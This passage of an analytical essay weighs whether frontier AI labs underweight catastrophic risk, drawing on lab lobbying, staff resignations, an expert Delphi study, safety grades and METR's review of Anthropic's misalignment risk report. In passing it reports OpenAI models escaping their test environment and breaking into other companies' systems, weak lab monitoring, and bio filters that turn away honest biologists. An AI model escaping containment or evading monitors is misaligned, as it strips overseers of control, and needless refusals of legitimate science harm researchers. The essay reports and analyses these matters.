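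Some details favour the kinder interpretation. Amodei wants the government to be able to block his own company's models. He also opposes using federal law to weaken stricter state rules, and says that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. These positions would be odd for a firm that only wanted protection from competition and liability.

Anthropic's private lobbying fits them less well. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. According to Tech Trenches, the bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a court to stop a model, and only if there was an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. It would also have overridden some state rules on disclosure and testing. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state rules.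 Because the draft differs from the essay, the essay alone is poor evidence of what Anthropic would accept, although the company may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass while preferring something stronger.

OpenAI made a more concrete sacrifice when its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published its perplexity results. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and Pachocki proposed that labs use it to compare and perhaps limit their models. A model that on average gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and better models have lower perplexity. Pachocki acknowledged that the results would show competitors where OpenAI stood, and Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, agrees that this was a real disadvantage.

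The measure would be a weak basis for a limit because it covers only pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. A cap just below GPT-4's perplexity would have permitted nearly all of the company's progress in that time, because the progress came from later stages of training. That could suit a lab that is strong in those stages. But OpenAI's pretraining has improved greatly since GPT-5.2, so a cap today would restrict OpenAI as well. Altman and Brockman named no number, date or enforcer, so a lab can easily support their proposal without making a commitment it could break.

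Labs gave up little in some of their public sacrifices. On the day Amodei published his September essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because the safety situation made it "an ill-advised moment to go public." OpenAI had already indicated that it was unlikely to be ready before 2027, while Anthropic was about to list. OpenAI therefore gave up almost nothing by making the remark, which could have embarrassed its rival. Tech Trenches raises a similar suspicion about Amodei's essays, each of which appeared close to a product launch or a share sale. But Anthropic launched products and raised money so often that autumn that almost any essay would have appeared close to one or the other.

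The order in which the companies slowed down is more informative than their statements. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model between August and September, and Anthropic then delayed pretraining. A lab that races only because of its rivals should slow down when they do. Anthropic did, but this is a single case, and the company continued its research and kept selling its new products.

A law can also make everyone safer while costing Anthropic and OpenAI less than it costs their challengers, and their executives may sincerely believe in the safety benefit while enjoying the advantage. Neither company has proposed a rule that would hurt itself most, such as a limit set just below the abilities of its next model while rivals still had room to catch up. Such a proposal would be a clearer test of their motives.

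## What insiders, outside reviewers and critics say

People who work at a lab can explain what its announcements leave out, such as what they feared, what they were told and why they went ahead. But everyone who gives an account has an employer, an investment or a cause to protect, and the people who speak up are not representative of everyone who knows what happened.

### Resignations and open letters

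In May 2024, Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI, where he had helped lead the team that was supposed to receive a fifth of the company's computing power. "Safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products," he wrote (quoted in Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Leike had first-hand knowledge, but he soon joined Anthropic, a competitor that gains when OpenAI looks careless.

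Less than a month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. They asked the companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organization. Six signatories withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

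By July 2026, signing a letter had become much safer. After OpenAI's models escaped their test environment, more than 1,100 employees of frontier labs, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development. Employees risked little by signing because their bosses had signed too, and because the letter asked for help in slowing everyone down rather than accusing any one company. The letter is therefore evidence that many insiders want a common rule, but it doesn't show that their managers ignore them.

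Some resignations are hard to use as evidence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, left in February 2026 and wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most," according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*, but he was writing about a series of world crises, and AI was only one of them.

David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI publishes with its major models, resigned in October 2026 because he thought the industry was not being nearly careful enough. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* notes that Robinson isn't very worried about human extinction. Robinson's criticism therefore can't be attributed to a prior belief in doom, but it is mostly about ordinary risks.

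### Jacob Coxon and the colleagues who stayed

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who worked on pretraining at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote on X. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports his argument that the labs' safety work can't withstand the pressure on it, though he did not call the work fake. He said that researchers see the danger and carry on because they expect a competitor to go faster if they stop. He also said that private companies should not make this decision alone.

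Coxon had little to gain financially. He left two months before his first Anthropic shares were due to vest, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and he still owned equity in OpenAI, which he criticized just as harshly. But he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors, though he feared it would have to. His testimony is good evidence that staff feel pressure to race, but not that Anthropic had already made any particular compromise on safety.

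Coxon also said that what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China helped people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, a lab may race harder than the actual competition requires.

More than 100 million people saw Coxon's post within days, while Leike's got 6.1 million views. Lichtenberg points out that a claim can spread through repetition whether or not it is true, and that the public had already turned against AI data centres by then. The size of Coxon's audience is therefore no reason to believe him more than Leike.

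Huamani (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that neither company immediately replied to the Associated Press. According to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*, an Anthropic spokesperson later said that the company had long been open about AI's benefits and risks and was building models with strong safeguards. The statement didn't address Coxon's claim that the safeguards would not hold up under competition.

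Evan Hubinger, a former colleague of Coxon's who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, agreed that AI could kill everyone and put the chance above 10% within a decade. He thought Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who also leads safety research there, said that more senior employees are generally more worried, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). A third former colleague, the researcher Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate." They disagreed with Coxon more about what to do than about the danger, since they believed they could do more good by staying.

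If Marks is right about senior staff, their ignorance is a poor explanation for Anthropic's speed. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year. A company worth $1 trillion that believed it faced this risk would gain about $5 billion a year by halving it, even if it cared only about its own value. That is many times what Anthropic appears to spend on computing power for safety research. Either the company fears falling behind, or it doesn't know how to buy such a reduction. Hubinger's remark that there is no plan suggests the second reason matters too.

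### Who says nothing

Until May 2024, OpenAI could threaten to cancel the vested equity of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists revealed the terms, OpenAI dropped them and said it would not take anyone's equity. Few people would have taken Kokotajlo's risk, so the silence of others who left before the change is weak evidence of what they thought. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, says that Meta still enforces an agreement of this kind.

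Worried employees also tend to leave the jobs where they could slow development. Suppose 200 of a lab's 1,000 capability researchers are very worried. If 100 of them move to safety teams and 50 resign, only 50 of the remaining 850 are very worried. The share has fallen from 20% to 6% without anyone changing their mind, and the people building the next model will find its risks more acceptable than the company's staff once did.

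People who think the danger is exaggerated have no reason to resign in protest or post about it, so they are also missing from the public record. After talking to Anthropic staff, Mowshowitz says many of them consider all the problems ordinary and expect to muddle through because they think they run things better than their competitors. A confidential survey of each lab's staff, with separate results for capability and safety teams, would be more informative than resignations.

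### What 272 experts think of competition

Outsiders have less to lose by speaking frankly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, a method in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 risks from AI, and each rated severity only for risks in their own field.

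One of the 24 risks was competitive dynamics, in which companies or states race for advantage and so become more likely to release unsafe systems. It scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6% chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before, and a 7% chance if they took pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. That was one of the largest reductions for any risk, so the experts seem to think the danger from racing can be reduced.

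The experts agreed much less about which risks matter most. When each chose three top concerns from the full list, only 26.8% picked the most popular one, weapons and cyberattacks. Random choices would have given every risk 12.5%. Competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular.

The 16.6% also covers disasters that are not exotic, because the study counted more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina, at $125 billion, would have qualified. The form of the question may have raised the numbers further. Experts divided their probability among five levels of severity, so someone who had no idea and divided it evenly would have put 20% on the worst. All 24 risks got at least 5% on that level, even with precautions. Forecasting tournaments that asked instead about 800 million deaths produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

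The panel is not fully independent of other research on this subject. Many panellists co-authored the study, and its authors include Cristian Trout, who wrote about AI insurance, and The Anh Han, who ran the race experiment.

The expert panel rated users and the public as the most vulnerable to nearly every risk. It rated developers of general-purpose AI as only moderately to highly vulnerable, but among the most responsible for dealing with the risks. These ratings match the externality argument, although the experts were not asked about economics.

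### Grades for the labs

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators. Seven outside reviewers read the evidence the institute had collected up to June 3, including the companies' survey answers, and graded each company in six areas. The institute then averaged their grades. The table shows the results for five frontier labs.

| Lab | Overall | Current harms | Existential safety |
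|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | D− | F |
| xAI | F | F | F |

Every lab except xAI, which failed both, did better on current harms than on existential safety. That is what one would expect if labs respond mainly to problems that customers and courts can see, but the reviewers may have set a higher standard for existential safety, where nobody knows what adequate work would look like. They also concluded that Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic and OpenAI, had weakened earlier promises to pause if their models became too dangerous.

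The Future of Life Institute says openly that it wants to put pressure on companies' reputations because competition may reward profits over safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the reviewers share the institute's concerns about advanced AI. Some indicators reward agreement with the institute, such as whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 statement, organized by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe. The reviewers' individual grades are secret, so outsiders can't check how much they disagreed.

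Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalizes developers who publish their models for anyone to adapt, because their customers add the safety controls. It also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe would itself be dangerous. The first argument is somewhat persuasive for everyday harms, where a bank or hospital knows its own needs. It is weaker for a pathogen, because someone who wants to make one will remove the controls. Mistral, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not complete the survey, so their grades partly measure how much they disclose.

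### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

A reviewer who can see a lab's private evidence should be able to say more than one who reads only its policies. In August 2026, Anthropic published a 186-page report on the risk that its models would cause a catastrophe. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains that the report covers misaligned models in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR reviewed the misalignment section in October.

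METR's best guess was that the risk was low as of July, as Anthropic had concluded. It based this mainly on the models not yet being capable enough to do catastrophic harm, rather than on Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had kept out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than it looked from outside.

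Both sides can cite this review. If present models can't cause a catastrophe, weak safeguards have so far exposed the public to little danger, and a lab that spends modestly on them may not be underweighting the risk yet. But this reassurance disappears as models improve, and METR believes Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed within a year. A lab that waits until the danger is real to build adequate safeguards may not finish them in time.

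METR had already criticized Anthropic in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered a report from February, for not adequately supporting its claim that the risk was very low. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but labs give it access and free use of their models, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. This gives METR some reason to stay on good terms with the labs, which makes its criticism more credible than its reassurance.

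### The case that labs exaggerate

Many critics think that labs pay exotic risks too much attention, at least in public. A company that says its product might end the world is also telling investors that the product is very powerful. The warnings may also lead to rules that established companies can afford to follow and challengers can't. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) argues that for years, talking about these risks had no downside for Anthropic and helped it stand out as the responsible lab. It also helped with hiring. At least one hire, Coxon, joined because of the company's reputation for safety.

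The same article says his resignation was probably not a stunt, because banks preparing to sell a company's shares don't want its head of alignment science to announce that it has no plan. It also predicted that Anthropic's prospectus would describe the risk of extinction in milder terms, such as regulation and reputation, but the S-1 included a warning about existential risks to humanity. In early 2015, before OpenAI existed or had anything to sell, Sam Altman called superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival.

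Coxon reported that executives tone down their fears for the press, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the warnings were mostly marketing. Axios reporters talked to dozens of people inside the labs over several months and also found them increasingly frightened. This is good evidence that the fear is sincere, but it doesn't show that the fear is justified, because people who spend their days with others who expect superintelligence may persuade one another.

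Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, offer the most developed alternative in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the economy because people and organizations had to adapt. They expect AI to spread slowly too, especially where mistakes are dangerous, which would leave time to find faults and control them with familiar methods such as audits, monitoring and restricted access. They also don't think competition always rewards carelessness. In self-driving cars, Waymo had a good safety record and did well, while Uber and Cruise gave up after serious accidents.

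Narayanan and Kapoor also object to treating an AI catastrophe as an event with known odds. They argue that we don't know whether the danger exists, and that further evidence might show its probability is practically zero. They therefore prefer measures that would help whether or not the danger is real, such as better defences against cyberattacks, and oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands. On this view, a lab could spend enough on safety overall but spend it on the wrong things.

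The break-ins of 2026 count against the argument from slow adoption, because the models got into other companies' systems during the labs' own tests, before customers had adopted anything. But OpenAI responded by cutting its training systems off from the internet, an ordinary control of the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. They and the labs' safety researchers mainly disagree about whether such controls would hold against a much more capable system.

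### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Other critics say that talk of extinction is itself harmful. In March 2023, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors published a statement against a Future of Life Institute open letter that had called for a six-month pause. They argued that concern about imaginary digital minds was drawing attention away from harms that companies were already causing by exploiting workers, taking data without permission and concentrating power. They wanted regulators to demand transparency and hold companies responsible. Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the dangers of language models, and now runs an institute that studies such harms, so she too has both relevant experience and a stake in the debate.

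Present harms are serious. The Safety Index describes a growing number of lawsuits alleging that chatbots run by OpenAI, Google and others encouraged self-harm in users who later died by suicide.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 participants in total, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or stressed its benefits, then asked how worried they were about different risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them much more throughout.

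Comparing two groups of 1,000 people would usually detect a shift of about six percentage points but could easily miss a two-point shift, so a small distraction effect remains possible. Reading a few headlines also differs from following the news for years. Most importantly, participants didn't have to divide limited resources. People can worry about two things at once, but a parliament has limited time and a lab has limited chips and researchers. The experiments therefore test the claim about public opinion much better than the claim about lawmakers or companies.

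### How a lab can exaggerate a risk and still neglect it

A lab can overstate a risk in public and still spend too little on reducing it. In the earlier invented example, where the yearly chance of catastrophe was 0.2%, a lab refused a $2 billion precaution that society would have wanted. Suppose the lab's leaders tell the public that the chance is 2%. Critics who accuse them of exaggerating are right, because that figure is ten times too high, but so are those who accuse the lab of underweighting the risk, because it still refuses to pay for the precaution.

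What labs say about risk and what they spend on it may even diverge for the same reason. A warning costs little and may attract recruits, customers and sympathetic regulators, whereas a delay costs revenue. A purely commercial company would therefore warn often and delay rarely. Real labs have accepted some costly delays, and Amodei recently listed others among Anthropic's sacrifices. According to Mowshowitz, these sacrifices include very aggressive filtering of questions about biology and a refusal to sell to Chinese companies. He accepts that they were expensive but thinks other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

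### If the probability is tiny

Some experts think an AI catastrophe is so unlikely that labs already do enough about it, or too much. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until late 2025, has long dismissed the idea that systems like today's could threaten humanity. He now runs a company developing a different kind of AI, so he has a commercial reason to stress the limits of language models, but he held this view long before he founded the company.

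Under the simple version of Jones's formula, a 1% risk justifies spending 1.8% of consumption on prevention, while a 0.01% risk, the lowest of the tournament forecasts, justifies only 0.018%. That is less than $6 billion a year even if applied to the whole of US GDP. Anthropic's computing power for safety research alone may cost around $700 million a year. Adding salaries and spending by other labs, governments and charities might bring the total close to the recommended amount. At that level of risk, a filter that turns away honest biologists would do real harm for little benefit.

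However, the low forecasts come largely from a 2022 tournament in which superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached it in July 2025. These forecasters did not necessarily underestimate AI's danger as well as its speed of improvement, but anyone who defends the labs' present budgets with a figure of 0.01% needs a more recent forecast.
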